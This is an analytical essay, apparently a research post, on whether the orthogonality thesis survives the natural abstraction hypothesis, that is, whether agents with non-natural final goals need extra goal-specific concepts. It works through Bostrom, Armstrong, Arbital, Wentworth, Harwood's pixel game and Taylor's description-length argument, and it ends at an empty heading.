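# The orthogonality thesis and whether arbitrary final goals need abstractions of their own

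## The orthogonality thesis and the idea of a natural abstraction

The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent can combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. An agent is anything that acts to bring something about, such as a person, an animal or a machine, and a final goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), gave the thesis its name and its usual wording. The thesis has since become a standard premise in arguments about the dangers of advanced AI, where people mostly use it against the hope that a clever enough machine would work out for itself what is right and then do it.

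The natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different minds will end up summarising the world in roughly the same way, with concepts like "tree" or "car". John Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, bases this guess on the observation that the physical world contains an enormous amount of detail, most of which makes no difference to anything far away.

These two ideas are related because an agent has to represent whatever its goal is about. If capable agents share a set of concepts, an agent can easily build some goals from them. Other goals may need additional concepts, and for those the orthogonality thesis might hold only if the agent does extra work to form them, or only in a weaker form.

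### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly, as the capacity for instrumental reasoning: working out which actions and intermediate aims would bring about a given goal. It covers prediction, planning and the fitting of means to ends. On this definition the thesis is less surprising than it first sounds. A search for good plans needs some standard for ranking them, but the search can run in the same way whatever the standard happens to be. Hence the geometrical name. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, with each point on the graph standing for a logically possible agent. (The picture is loose, since final goals have no natural order from low to high.)

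He argues first from the size of the space of possible minds. Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem about as different as two people can be, yet their brains had the same layers, types of neuron and neurotransmitters. Our sense of how much minds can differ comes from a small and closely related sample. An evolved alien would probably share some of our motives, to do with food, injury or offspring, because evolution tends to produce them. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things. It might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, calculate the digits of pi for ever, or maximise the number of paperclips in existence.

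Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online encyclopedia article by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, gives a numerical version of this argument. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible minds, each of which is a chance for the statement "some mind has property P" to be true. The article concedes that this works equally well for any property. The argument is useful against the assumption that all minds resemble ours, but it provides little evidence about goals in particular.

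An obvious objection is that enough intelligence would bring certain beliefs with it, for example about what is morally right, and that those beliefs would bring motives. David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, gives one way of blocking this. He held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act and that some desire must be present as well. But plenty of philosophers reject Hume's view, and Bostrom does not want the thesis to depend on it. He offers three ways in which the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong:

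- An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs incline it to do.
- Even arbitrarily high intelligence might not force an agent to acquire the beliefs that motivate on their own.
- Someone might build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, and still be able to direct it at any goal.

A critic could doubt any of these possibilities, but they show that someone can reject Hume without having to reject orthogonality.

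Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality, which some philosophers define more demandingly. He uses an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, a man with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference". The man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he does not care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, which is all Bostrom means by "intelligence" here. Similarly, Bostrom argues that even if there are moral truths that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a superb planner might lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

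The usual argument that AI threatens human survival combines the orthogonality thesis, which uses this narrow definition of intelligence, with the premise that machines may become superintelligent. The philosophers Müller and Michael Cannon think the second premise needs a broader notion of general intelligence. If they are right, the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. That would be a problem for the argument about risk, but it wouldn't refute the thesis as a claim about planners.

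Bostrom qualifies the thesis in several ways. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for very complex motivations. An agent may count as having a goal only if the goal is tied into how it makes decisions, which takes processing power. An intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible without being easy to build.

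Bostrom adds another qualification later in the paper, where he explains why agents would normally try to preserve their final goals. If part of a goal takes a lot of storage or processing, and a situation where it matters is unlikely to come up, the agent has a reason to delete that part. So Bostrom already granted that goals take up room in a mind, and that an agent could be better off with a simpler goal.

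### Existence and extra difficulty

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong writes that the orthogonality thesis, "taken literally, is false", and defends a restricted version. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants to be much less efficient might start out brilliant but would not remain so, and it is hard to see how it could have become brilliant. Other goals are too complex. An agent cannot function as an intelligent being if writing down its goal takes five planets' worth of material, or if it needs twenty years each time it checks what the goal is. Armstrong drops the idea that intelligence and goals "freely vary" and claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal of feasible complexity that does not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence.

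Armstrong's argument begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that pursues whatever reward signal it is given. No computer could run AIXI. But suppose an agent like it, with unlimited resources and some goal G, tried to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue G. Anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis has to say that for some G this agent must fail, and that a human society, strongly motivated and given a million years and ample resources, must fail too. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, and for most goals he seems right.

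Still, the argument shows only that a machine pursuing G could exist, not whether it would be larger or slower than an equally capable machine with some other goal. The complexity restriction does not settle this either, because it rules out only goals that cripple the agent, and a goal that took up one per cent more memory would be allowed. Armstrong also assumes that the goal is measurable, so that it can be paired with a reward signal, and he explicitly sets aside the question of what measuring it involves. That question is easy to ignore for paperclips, but measuring a stranger goal may be most of the work, since an agent must be able to represent something before it can measure it.

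Arbital distinguishes two forms of the thesis, and this distinction matters more here than any other in the literature. The weak form, which is similar to Armstrong's claim, is that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. The strong form adds that such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of working out what would achieve the goal (the goal's computational tractability).

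Yudkowsky explains the strong form by imagining aliens who offer us a fortune for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble figuring out how to make a great many. We would not forget to eat, and we would do scientific research if it led to more paperclips. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake faces the same factual questions about how many paperclips a given policy would produce and how to find a policy that produces many. More generally, let U be a function that scores outcomes. The strong form implies that if you could work out how to get a high score on U when paid to do so, an agent that simply wants a high score can be at least as good at it without being twisted, inefficient or blind to some fact about itself.

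The comparison also shows which goals fall outside the claim. One of Yudkowsky's examples is the goal of making the SHA-512 hash of the quantum state of the universe equal zero as often as possible. SHA-512 is a standard procedure that turns any digital file into a 512-bit number, and changing a single bit of the file changes the number beyond recognition. Nobody could pursue this goal competently, paid or unpaid. An agent that wanted it would fail too, but this doesn't count against the thesis because the failure would come from the goal. The thesis also doesn't cover every agent design. One computable relative of AIXI can only care about direct functions of its sensory input, and would be hard to rework to care about something like making diamonds in the world.

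So weak orthogonality could be true while strong orthogonality is false. An agent might be possible for every feasible goal, yet some of those agents might need more memory or computation than others of equal ability, for reasons unrelated to how hard their goals are to achieve. How often this could happen depends on what counts as part of a goal's tractability. In a discussion of *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant objected that some goals will not fit into a limited agent's world model, the internal model it uses to predict the results of its actions. Another replied by counting the complexity of a goal's concepts as part of its tractability. That reply protects the strong form but leaves it with little content. According to Arbital's article, the thesis should be true in practice, rather than because of a convenient definition of the optimisation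 problem.

Neither form is about which agents will actually exist. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the move from "such an agent is possible" to "such an agent is likely", or even to the view that an agent's intelligence is no evidence about its motivation. In one small poll reported there, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals, though the wording was ambiguous and a reworded poll gave a different result. The post is right that Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments that such agents are possible do little to settle how likely they are. Bostrom himself says that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand grains, would be easier to create than one with human-like values.

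### Natural abstractions

In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview on the research podcast AXRP, Wentworth uses the water bottle beside him as an example. The bottle consists of roughly 10^24 particles, but to pick it up and move it around, he needs only about six numbers, three for its position and three for its orientation. If the lid can open, he needs a few more. This short list is an abstraction, or concept, meaning a summary of part of the world that keeps some information and discards the rest.

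Discarding so much detail is safe because most of it never reaches distant parts of a system. Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* illustrates this with a box of balls that bounce off each other without losing energy. Any small uncertainty about where the balls start grows with each collision, until an observer knows nothing useful about individual positions or speeds. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, and physicists use these quantities to describe a gas. According to what Wentworth calls the telephone theorem, in a world where things directly affect only their neighbours, the only information that still matters at a great distance is information that each step along the way preserves almost perfectly, because noise wipes out the rest.

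The natural abstraction hypothesis has three parts. First, most physical systems abstract well, meaning that a summary with far fewer variables than the system can capture everything about it that is relevant far away. Second, a wide variety of cognitive systems, including ones built very differently from us, will learn and use approximately the same summaries. Third, these summaries include the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Wentworth regards the first and third parts as empirical claims and the second as a partly mathematical claim that one would ideally prove.

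The second part is weaker than it may sound. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked which agents would converge, Wentworth answered that his mathematics did not yet address the question. He added that a system can perform well without using natural abstractions. It could encrypt its inputs, decrypt its outputs, and have what looks like pure noise in between. He expects convergence to come from the pressures that shape real systems, which favour strategies that keep working when the data change a little. A natural abstraction, then, is one that a wide variety of capable systems in the same environment would come to use, though there may be possible agents that do without it. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes a more modest alternative, that such convergence is real but can break down when the design or the training changes. Experiments are needed to find out how much different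 systems' abstractions overlap in practice.

### Natural and non-natural goals

Wentworth connects abstractions to goals through human values. He told AXRP that he cares about his trousers, windows and trees, and not much about fluctuations in quantum fields. If that is typical, most human goals are about things that already have natural abstractions. A non-natural goal is a final goal that one cannot state simply in terms of natural abstractions, and a goal can be non-natural in two quite different ways.

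A recombined goal joins ordinary concepts by an unusual rule. The goal of Parfit's man, for example, combines the familiar concepts "pain", "future" and "Tuesday" by a rule that is odd but short. Anyone who has those concepts can tell how well a given week went by his standards.

A fine-detail goal depends on information that natural abstractions discard. For example, an agent might want the number of molecules moving leftwards in the wall of Wentworth's water bottle to be even at noon. The six numbers that describe the bottle would not help, and neither would any other ordinary summary, because a single molecule changing direction changes the answer. However well it planned, an agent with only ordinary concepts could not tell whether it had succeeded. Yudkowsky's hash goal is an extreme case, since every recorded bit of the universe's state can affect the score. An agent with such a goal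 would have trouble acting as well as observing, at least from a distance, because, as Wentworth notes, the information that persists over a distance is also the only channel for influencing things far away.

The most famous example in the debate, the paperclip maximiser, is neither of these. A paperclip is a solid object that people make, count, sell and have a common word for, and an agent that understood offices would probably have the concept whatever it wanted. According to LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, paperclips served as the example because nobody was likely to build such a machine and because they carry little emotional weight. Neither reason concerns how hard paperclips are to represent. The entry's newer name refers to tiny molecular squiggles in the shape of paperclips. These sound more alien, but one can still recognise and count squiggles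 of a fixed shape, much as chemists do with molecules, so their small size does not by itself make them details that an abstraction would discard. Sand grains and the digits of pi are also ordinary concepts.

The stock examples therefore show that a goal can be worthless by human standards and still be easy to represent. They leave open whether an agent with a non-natural final goal needs extra concepts just to represent that goal, while an agent with a natural one can use the concepts it already has for reasoning about the world.

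## The argument that non-natural goals need extra concepts

The argument that an agent with a non-natural goal does need extra concepts has six steps:

1. Reasoning about the world that is both cheap and correct uses natural abstractions.
2. An agent needs such reasoning to achieve almost anything, so capable agents use natural abstractions whatever their final goals are.
3. An agent with a natural goal can state that goal in the same abstractions and needs no others.
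4. An agent with a non-natural goal cannot do this. It also needs goal-specific concepts, meaning concepts that it has no use for except to represent its goal.
5. Such an agent therefore carries a burden that an equally capable agent with a natural goal does not.
6. Strong orthogonality, which allows no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal, is therefore false.

No single text seems to make the whole argument, though a reader's comment on LessWrong comes closest. The reader grants that agents with very different goals will share concepts for instrumental purposes, but says that an agent with non-natural final goals will need a "supplementary set" of concepts to describe those goals. The reader does not discuss the burden of these extra concepts or strong orthogonality. The whole argument also requires Wentworth's reasons for thinking that capable agents share concepts, and an argument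 about description length from the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who criticises strong orthogonality without relying on natural abstractions.

Weak orthogonality holds even if every step of the argument is right, because an agent with some extra concepts can still exist and be extremely intelligent.

### Why agents with different goals would share concepts

The reason for step 1 comes from Wentworth's reply in the comments on Alfred Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural*, a LessWrong post that attacks the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth argued that an agent can always do without a given abstraction by reasoning at a lower level, in the extreme case by simulating everything down to the quantum level. That reasoning would be correct, but it could take exponentially more computing power or training data. If the agent instead uses a summary that does not match the world, its predictions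 will be wrong and it will act less effectively. On this view, an agent has to use natural abstractions to reason both correctly and efficiently. Wentworth does not prove this, so the argument can be no stronger than the natural abstraction hypothesis.

Step 2 extends this to agents with any final goal, on the grounds that very different goals call for much the same means. On Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip maximiser doesn't need curiosity to be good at science. If electromagnetism is useful for making paperclips, a good planner will find that out and study it. Anyone who says the maximiser would never study electromagnetism because it lacks curiosity is claiming to know a better way of getting paperclips than the agent does.

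*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel) proves that any agent able to generalise across goals that take several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The model has to become more accurate as the agent performs better or takes on more complex goals, and an observer can extract it from the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. This supports the idea that capable agents have to understand the world, but leaves open which concepts they use to do so. The proof also concerns agents that can pursue many goals, whereas the agent in step 2 may have only one.

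Some goals require little understanding. An agent that only wants to keep a room at 20 degrees needs little more than a thermometer reading. Wentworth accepts this, and says that agents will converge on the same concepts only if fairly general abilities are useful for their goals and they actually acquire those abilities. Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, asked him whether abstractions depend on an agent's goals. In part of his answer, Wentworth imagined a game in which the players learn what counts as winning only late in the game. Until then, a sensible player gathers resources and information, and builds tools that would help with many possible ways of winning. That player will learn many concepts before knowing which of them the goal involves.

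### Which goals need more than the shared concepts

Step 3 assumes that an agent already has every natural concept, which is easy to miss because the step looks true by definition. A concept can be natural, in the sense that all capable agents would arrive at it if they had to deal with the thing in question, even if a particular agent has never learned it. Wentworth says that a fully general agent must be *able* to use nearly all the natural abstractions in its environment, but that it may learn some of them only when it needs them. For example, wanting one species of orchid to flourish is a natural goal, but most agents with other goals would never learn to tell that species from its relatives. An agent with this goal may therefore have to learn a concept for the sake of the goal.

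Step 4 is false of recombined goals, since Parfit's man needs no concepts that other people lack. His odd rule about Tuesdays takes some memory, but so would the rule "as many trees as possible". Only fine-detail goals could need concepts of their own in the way the argument requires.

Even then, the extra concept may be no use for planning. Soto raised the case of an agent that cares where a particular particle in a gas will be. Wentworth replied that pressure, temperature and volume are still the right summary for this agent. Unless it starts with extremely precise measurements, the agent can predict the particle's later position as well from those three numbers as from anything else it could record. If the agent cares about something finer, such as the tenth binary digit of the particle's position, no summary helps and it might as well guess. Such an agent must represent "the position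 of that particle" in some way to have the goal at all, but it can't do anything with that representation.

The argument needs a goal about details that ordinary summaries leave out but that last long enough for an agent to measure and change them. Suppose an agent wants the heavier carbon atoms in a certain diamond to form a particular pattern. Atoms in a diamond hardly move from their places, and the pattern makes almost no difference to how the stone looks, cuts or sells, so a jeweller's concept of the diamond leaves it out. The agent has to make a summary of the diamond that includes the pattern and keep it up to date, which hardly any other goal would give it a reason to do. That summary is a goal-specific concept, but it is less alien than the phrase might suggest, because the agent can describe the pattern in words that any chemist knows, such as "atom", "isotope" and "position".

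### From extra concepts to extra cost

The best support for step 5 is Taylor's point about reuse, which is part of what she calls the obliqueness thesis. She holds that an agent does not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed, and that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without bringing all agents to the same ones. She has a separate argument based on how agents revise the terms they use to describe the world. The 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* builds on her thesis and refers to a "compute penalty", but its main example is paperclips, for which there is a natural concept.

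Taylor reads strong orthogonality as a claim about the length of the code that specifies an agent. Writing L for description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies something, the claim is roughly:

L(agent) ≈ L(intelligence) + L(goal) + a constant

If the goal can use machinery the intelligence already contains, the shortest program for the whole agent will be shorter than this sum. Taylor's example is a mind that constructs algebraic structures and looks for analogies between them and the world. Values stated in terms of those structures would take few additional bits, because the code for the structures is already there. Sharing code then shortens the program more for some combinations of intelligence and goal than for others, which contradicts strong orthogonality as she reads it.

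On this picture, the difference arises because natural goals shorten an agent's description, not because other goals lengthen it. An agent whose goal has nothing in common with the rest of its mind has a description about as long as the sum in the formula, and an agent whose goal reuses existing concepts has a shorter one. Taylor's point doesn't establish which goals reuse existing concepts, and in a mind with a peculiar architecture they would be peculiar goals. The conclusion that natural goals generally add less to the description depends on the earlier claim that capable minds mostly contain the same concepts. A short description also doesn't guarantee little computation, since a short program can take a very long time to run.

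In the comments on Arbital's article, Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had different standards for how large the burden could be before strong orthogonality was false. Yudkowsky suggested that the thesis would be true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95 per cent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as technologically sophisticated. Christiano had assumed that 95 per cent was too low, and that efficiency should approach 100 per cent as the system became more sophisticated.

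A small burden would be acceptable by Yudkowsky's standard, and perhaps by Christiano's. If a goal needs a fixed number of extra concepts, they take up a smaller share of a mind as it grows. A burden that grew with the agent would be a problem. An agent that wanted the heavier atoms arranged in *every* diamond would have more to keep track of with each diamond it acquired, whereas one that wanted only diamonds could just count them.

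Step 6 also depends on what counts as part of the difficulty of the goal itself. Arbital's article includes only the problem of finding outward actions that achieve outward goals. If an agent needed a special trick to keep wanting something, that would count against the thesis. It is less clear how to classify the difficulty of representing the goal, because anyone searching for ways to achieve a goal must represent it somehow, even someone who is paid to do so.

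### Harwood's pixel game

Harwood invented a very small world to show that an agent's goals help determine which concepts it forms. The world is a board of 6 by 6 pixels, each black or white. The agent sees the whole board and knows the position of its cursor. It can move the cursor one square up, down, left or right, or flip the colour of the pixel under it. After a million time steps, the agent receives a score and the board resets to a random arrangement, with the cursor in the top left corner.

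Suppose the agent gets a point for each black pixel in the top half of the board and each white pixel in the bottom half. It could get a perfect score with a separate instruction for each of the 36 pixels, such as "if the cursor is on this pixel and the pixel is white, flip it", but this would use a lot of memory. If training penalises long programs, Harwood expects a shorter one that sorts the pixels into "top half" and "bottom half" and has one rule for each. Those two categories are abstractions because they keep the one fact about a pixel's position that affects the score and discard its exact coordinates.

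Harwood then imagines two agents that see the same board, can make the same moves, and must both keep their programs short. They differ only in their utility functions, the rules that score outcomes for them. Agent A gets the score just described. Agent B gets a point for each white pixel on the outer rim of the board and each black pixel in the 4-by-4 square in the middle. Harwood suspects that A would form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B "outer rim" and "middle square", because neither agent has any use for the other's pair. He concludes that agents need similar utility functions to converge on similar concepts.

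Harwood did not train any agents on the game, but his guess about what they would learn is plausible. It is less clear what the game shows about natural abstractions. The pixels do not affect one another, and in a random arrangement the colour of one doesn't help predict the colour of the next, so a natural abstraction would have nothing to summarise. The scoring rule is the only reason to group the squares. The game doesn't reward general abilities either, since an agent only has to visit squares and flip some of them. It is also an odd test of the asymmetry claim, because each agent needs concepts that only its own goal requires. One pair of concepts might take more bits to specify than the other, but the structure of the world supplies neither pair.

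Wentworth replied that agents do *not* need similar utility functions to converge. He said that if capable agents with different utility functions failed to converge, that would be one of the most standard ways of refuting the natural abstraction hypothesis. Similarly, he said that humans cannot see infrared or radio waves but came to use both concepts as their abilities grew.

Harwood then checked his understanding with an extreme case, asking whether even an agent whose utility function is about particular atoms being in exact positions would use the natural abstractions for instrumental reasons. Wentworth agreed that it would. His only correction was to the suggestion that modelling the world in any other way might be impossible, since he had claimed that it would take vastly more resources. This is as close as the two come to the asymmetry claim. They agree about the concepts the agent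 would use to get things done, but don't discuss what concepts it would use to represent the atom positions in its goal.

### When one agent has to predict another

Another commenter on Harwood's post asked what counts as "nature" in the game. If nature is only the board, then none of the four concepts is natural, since they all come from the utility functions. If nature includes the agents or their utility functions, then "top half" and "bottom half" are natural whenever A is playing. The commenter then puts both agents on the same board. A now has to predict what B will do in order to do well, so it will learn "outer rim" and "middle square" if it is capable enough of learning. B has the same reason to learn A's concepts, so all four become natural for both players.

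Each agent would have a reason to learn the pattern. The two scoring rules call for the same colour on 18 of the squares and opposite colours on the other 18, so each agent would keep finding that the other had undone half of its work. An agent that understood the pattern could anticipate this.

The LessWrong reader who wrote of a "supplementary set" doubted whether anyone but a religious Jew would naturally form the concept of a kosher animal, but added that an AI would form it if modelling human behaviour mattered enough. A supermarket buyer who isn't religious may need the concept for the same reason. An agent can therefore learn a concept specific to some goal because it needs to predict others who have that goal, and it would already have the concept if it later adopted the goal itself.

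The reply works only where somebody has a reason to predict the agent. If an agent lived alone with its diamond, nobody else would have any use for its pattern. Harwood gives the example of the honeybee, which has a concept of the dance another bee performs when there are flowers about 40 metres away. Humans can learn what the dance means, but it took years of study by people who particularly wanted to understand bees, and Harwood objects to calling that natural convergence. The commenter partly agrees, saying that the bees' concept is natural for anyone seeking to understand bees "but in a trivial way".

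### Harwood's conjecture about goals that fail

Harwood also suggests separating two claims that the natural abstraction hypothesis conflates: that the world contains an objective set of abstractions, and that most agents will use it. The first could be true without the second. General relativity may be the correct way to think about gravity, for instance, but an agent whose goals require only Newton's mechanics need never learn it. To show that agents will use the objective set, someone would have to show that it is also the most useful one.

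Harwood proposes trying to prove that an agent cannot maximise a utility function, or at least can do no better than acting at random, unless the function is stated in terms of that set of abstractions. If this were proved, someone could still build an agent with some other utility function, but the agent would not succeed. Any agent that did achieve its goals would have to use those abstractions, and its goals would have to be expressible in terms of them. He offers this as a direction for research and asks whether anyone has worked on it.

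If the conjecture were true, it would weaken the argument against strong orthogonality. The strong form doesn't cover goals that nobody could achieve, such as Yudkowsky's goal about the hash of the universe. If all non-natural goals were unachievable, none of them could be a counterexample.

As stated, though, the conjecture is probably too broad. It fits the agent that cares about one particle in a gas, but not the agent with the diamond, which could succeed with good enough instruments. If the conjecture also covers recombined goals, it is wrong about them, because Parfit's man can get what he wants by booking all his dental appointments for Tuesdays.

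### Whether natural goals select concepts too

The orchid example suggested that an agent with a natural goal may also have to learn concepts for the sake of that goal. In *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), Beren Millidge gives a reason to expect this in trained systems. In a fully modular agent, the world model, the planner and the reward function are separate parts, so a designer can replace the reward function without changing the others. But planning from scratch with a full world model takes a lot of computation, so developers often train a network end to end on a single reward instead, as in the original work on deep Q-learning, a method for learning which actions earn the most reward. Such a network ignores information that matters only for other rewards and cannot recover it later.

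According to Millidge, flexibility takes a lot of resources because a flexible agent must keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal in case it needs that information for another goal. He is writing about agents that can switch goals while running, which readers of the post pointed out is different from strong orthogonality. But if he is right about training, an ordinary goal shapes an agent's concepts just as an odd one does. A narrow agent with an odd goal might even need fewer resources than a general agent with a natural one, so a fair comparison has to hold ability fixed.

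The asymmetry claim is therefore too strong as it stands. Natural goals can also require goal-specific concepts, so the remaining difference is in how hard those concepts are to learn, though it could still be large. People realised that something must make the trees of one species alike long before anyone could sequence DNA, and a moderate sample of the trees is enough to estimate the genome they share. The agent that cares about orchids can likewise learn its concept from a few plants and apply it to the rest. The agent with the diamond can't do this, because it could examine every other diamond on Earth without learning where the heavy atoms are in its own.

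Wentworth resists the idea that concepts differ only by degree. When a commenter on Harwood's post suggested that naturalness might be a matter of how few resources an abstraction requires, Wentworth repeated that an agent without natural abstractions is either reasoning very inefficiently or getting things wrong. He also thinks that the natural abstractions in an environment form a discrete set, and that weaker or more specialised agents use only part of it. If so, there is a sharp line between concepts inside the set and those outside it. But we couldn't use that line to work out how much extra work a given agent has to do, because the agent may have to learn a concept inside the set purely for its goal, and may be able to build one outside the set from parts it already has.

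Alex Altair, who discussed these questions with Harwood, suggested that a small change to an agent's utility function might change its abstractions only slightly, and that it might take an "exponentially different" utility function to change them a lot. If so, only very contrived goals could produce strange concepts. Testing this would require a way to measure the distance between two utility functions and between two sets of concepts, and Harwood had found no work that defines these distances.

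The forum post *Natural Abstraction* describes a simple game that might help with this argument. An agent sees a situation, writes a message about it, and then chooses an action using only that message. Its payoff depends on both the situation and the action. If there are fewer possible messages than situations, every agent has to leave something out, whatever its goal, and its utility function determines which distinctions it can do without. A natural abstraction would be a way of writing the message that suited most utility functions. The disadvantage of having an unusual goal would be how much worse an agent did by writing its message that way instead of in a way designed for its own goal.

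## The reply that any goal can be pursued as a means

The argument for extra concepts assumes that a strange final goal requires concepts that the rest of an agent's thinking does not. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can reply that capable agents routinely pursue strange targets as means to something else. If an agent can plan for a target when somebody pays it to, it already has what it needs to plan for the same target as a final goal.

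### The alien who pays for paperclips

The standard version of this reply is Yudkowsky's example, on Arbital, of an alien who pays us for every paperclip we make. The number of paperclips a policy would produce is a matter of fact that doesn't depend on whether the agent wants paperclips for the pay or for their own sake.

Yudkowsky suggests that we can think of an agent that wants paperclips as answering only questions of fact. It works out which action leads to the most paperclips and takes that action. It can do this without being wrong about anything, and without judging that paperclips are good or that a world full of them would be better than ours.

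Yudkowsky describes what would refute the claim that such an agent can do at least as well as a hired one. The claim would be false if an agent could go on wanting paperclips only with a mental defect that stopped it from noticing how pointless they are and also made it worse at planning. A superintelligence working for pay would not have this defect, so it would make more paperclips.

The claim covers only goals about results. It leaves out "make the number of apples on this table both even and odd", which nobody could do for any amount of money. It also leaves out "make paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips", which concerns how the agent thinks as well as what it brings about.

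### One more target at the end of a chain

Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* addresses the related objection that agents which want resources for their own sake will always be better at getting them than agents which want them only for making paperclips. Its answer starts with an agent that wants paperclips and plans by setting itself a chain of subgoals. The first might be to control matter, the second to explore the universe for matter, the third to build interstellar probes, the twentieth to lay rails for a cart full of titanium, and the twenty-fifth to push a lever upwards.

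An agent must achieve each subgoal without spoiling the goals above it. For example, an agent that wants paperclips must not acquire matter in a way that prevents it from turning that matter into paperclips. Competent agents handle conditions like this constantly. An agent that couldn't would be unable to win a game of Go, or even to walk across a room without tangling its limbs. Most of the paperclip agent's thinking goes into tasks such as designing probes and factories, which it would do in much the same way if it only wanted to hoard matter. When it lays rails to move titanium, it hardly needs to consult its final goal, because the best way to move titanium depends very little on what the titanium is for.

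That argument is about whether an agent is worse at achieving a goal when it pursues that goal only as a means. The reply to the asymmetry claim depends on the converse, that an agent is not much worse at achieving a goal when it wants that goal for its own sake. The chain of subgoals supports both, because the agent does most of the same work in either case.

The title includes the word "almost", and the article allows that checking plans against a complicated final goal might take, say, 5 per cent more computation. In its example, an agent whose goal is a flourishing future for sentient beings would have to make sure that none of its own computations were sentient. The agent would accept the extra computation, because subsystems that skipped the check could work against its goal.

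In the comments on Arbital's main article, Christiano gave a reason to expect some overhead of this kind. He suggested that below a certain scale it may be impossible to direct generic behaviour towards an arbitrary goal, so the behaviour itself has to reflect the goal. For instance, if an agent used only 0.0000001 per cent of its storage for its goal, the goal could influence its behaviour only so finely. Agents with more complex goals would then have to do at least slightly more work. Christiano offered this as one of several possibilities, and thought it more important that nobody really understands what is going on here.

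A commenter on *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) suggested a way to limit this overhead. A very large AI could put an internal price on everything it uses, such as iron ore and robot-hours, and look for local changes to its plans that would "make money" at those prices. The final goal would affect the prices, but the part of the system that lays rails would need only the prices. Another commenter replied that some side effects, such as damage to the AI's reputation among humans, might be too hard to price.

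### Passwords, barcodes and chocolate biscuits

Paperclips are a poor test of the asymmetry claim because there is a natural concept for them. But instrumental reasoning also has to deal with targets that an agent would otherwise have no reason to pick out. To get into your bank account, you have to type one exact string of characters. The last digit of a 13-digit barcode number has to make the digits add up to a multiple of ten after you multiply every second digit by three. British value-added tax treats chocolate-covered biscuits and chocolate-covered cakes differently, so a bakery has to know where the law draws the line. Anyone who measures in feet has to use a unit that could easily have been an inch longer.

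An agent can't work out any of these from physics or know in advance which ones it will come across, so an agent that can do a wide range of jobs must be able to form special-purpose concepts on demand. It can use the same ability to represent a non-natural final goal. For example, someone who wanted, for no further reason, to own as many products as possible with barcodes ending in 7 would not need a new kind of mind to represent that goal.

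Barcodes are arguably natural abstractions in a society with shops, just as the concept of a kosher animal is useful to a supermarket buyer. But the agent still has to learn such concepts as they come up, and this reply requires only that it can.

So the asymmetry claim is wrong if it means that non-natural goals require a special ability, though they may still require special content. An agent with a non-natural final goal has to keep its special concept for as long as it has the goal, whereas a hotel guest can forget the door code after checking out. A hired agent can also turn down a target that isn't worth the effort, but an agent can't do that with its own final goal. Still, a general agent already deals with thousands of names, codes and rules, so adding one more concept for a goal like the one about barcodes would make almost no difference.

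### Targets that are hard to check

Passwords and barcodes are easy to deal with partly because somebody has written down the rule or built a machine that applies it. If you type the wrong password, you find out at once. Fine-detail goals may not be like this, so the next question is what would happen if the alien offered payment for pursuing them.

Suppose the alien pays for arranging the heavier carbon atoms in a certain diamond into a particular pattern. A capable agent would build instruments, map the heavier atoms and find a way to move them. It would need the same goal-specific concept as an agent that wanted the pattern for its own sake. So the reply works here in that wanting the pattern takes no more than making it for money. But both agents have to keep track of where the heavier atoms are, which a jeweller can ignore, and in a one-carat stone, with about 10^22 atoms, that could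 be a lot of information.

Now suppose the alien has perfect instruments and pays whenever an even number of molecules in the wall of a water bottle are moving left at noon. The hired agent would collect the money about half the time and could do nothing to improve its chances. An agent that wanted an even number for its own sake would do equally well, but only because neither agent can plan for that outcome. The same is true of Yudkowsky's goal about the hash of the universe.

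None of these examples shows that wanting something takes more than pursuing it for pay. But the asymmetry claim compares two goals, such as having diamonds and having diamonds with a certain pattern, whereas the alien case compares two agents with the same goal. Even if wanting the pattern takes no more than making it to order, wanting the pattern could still take more than wanting diamonds. A commenter on Arbital's article similarly said that the argument from tractability seemed to be about how hard different goals are to accomplish, not how hard they are to hold.

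### What the exemption leaves in dispute

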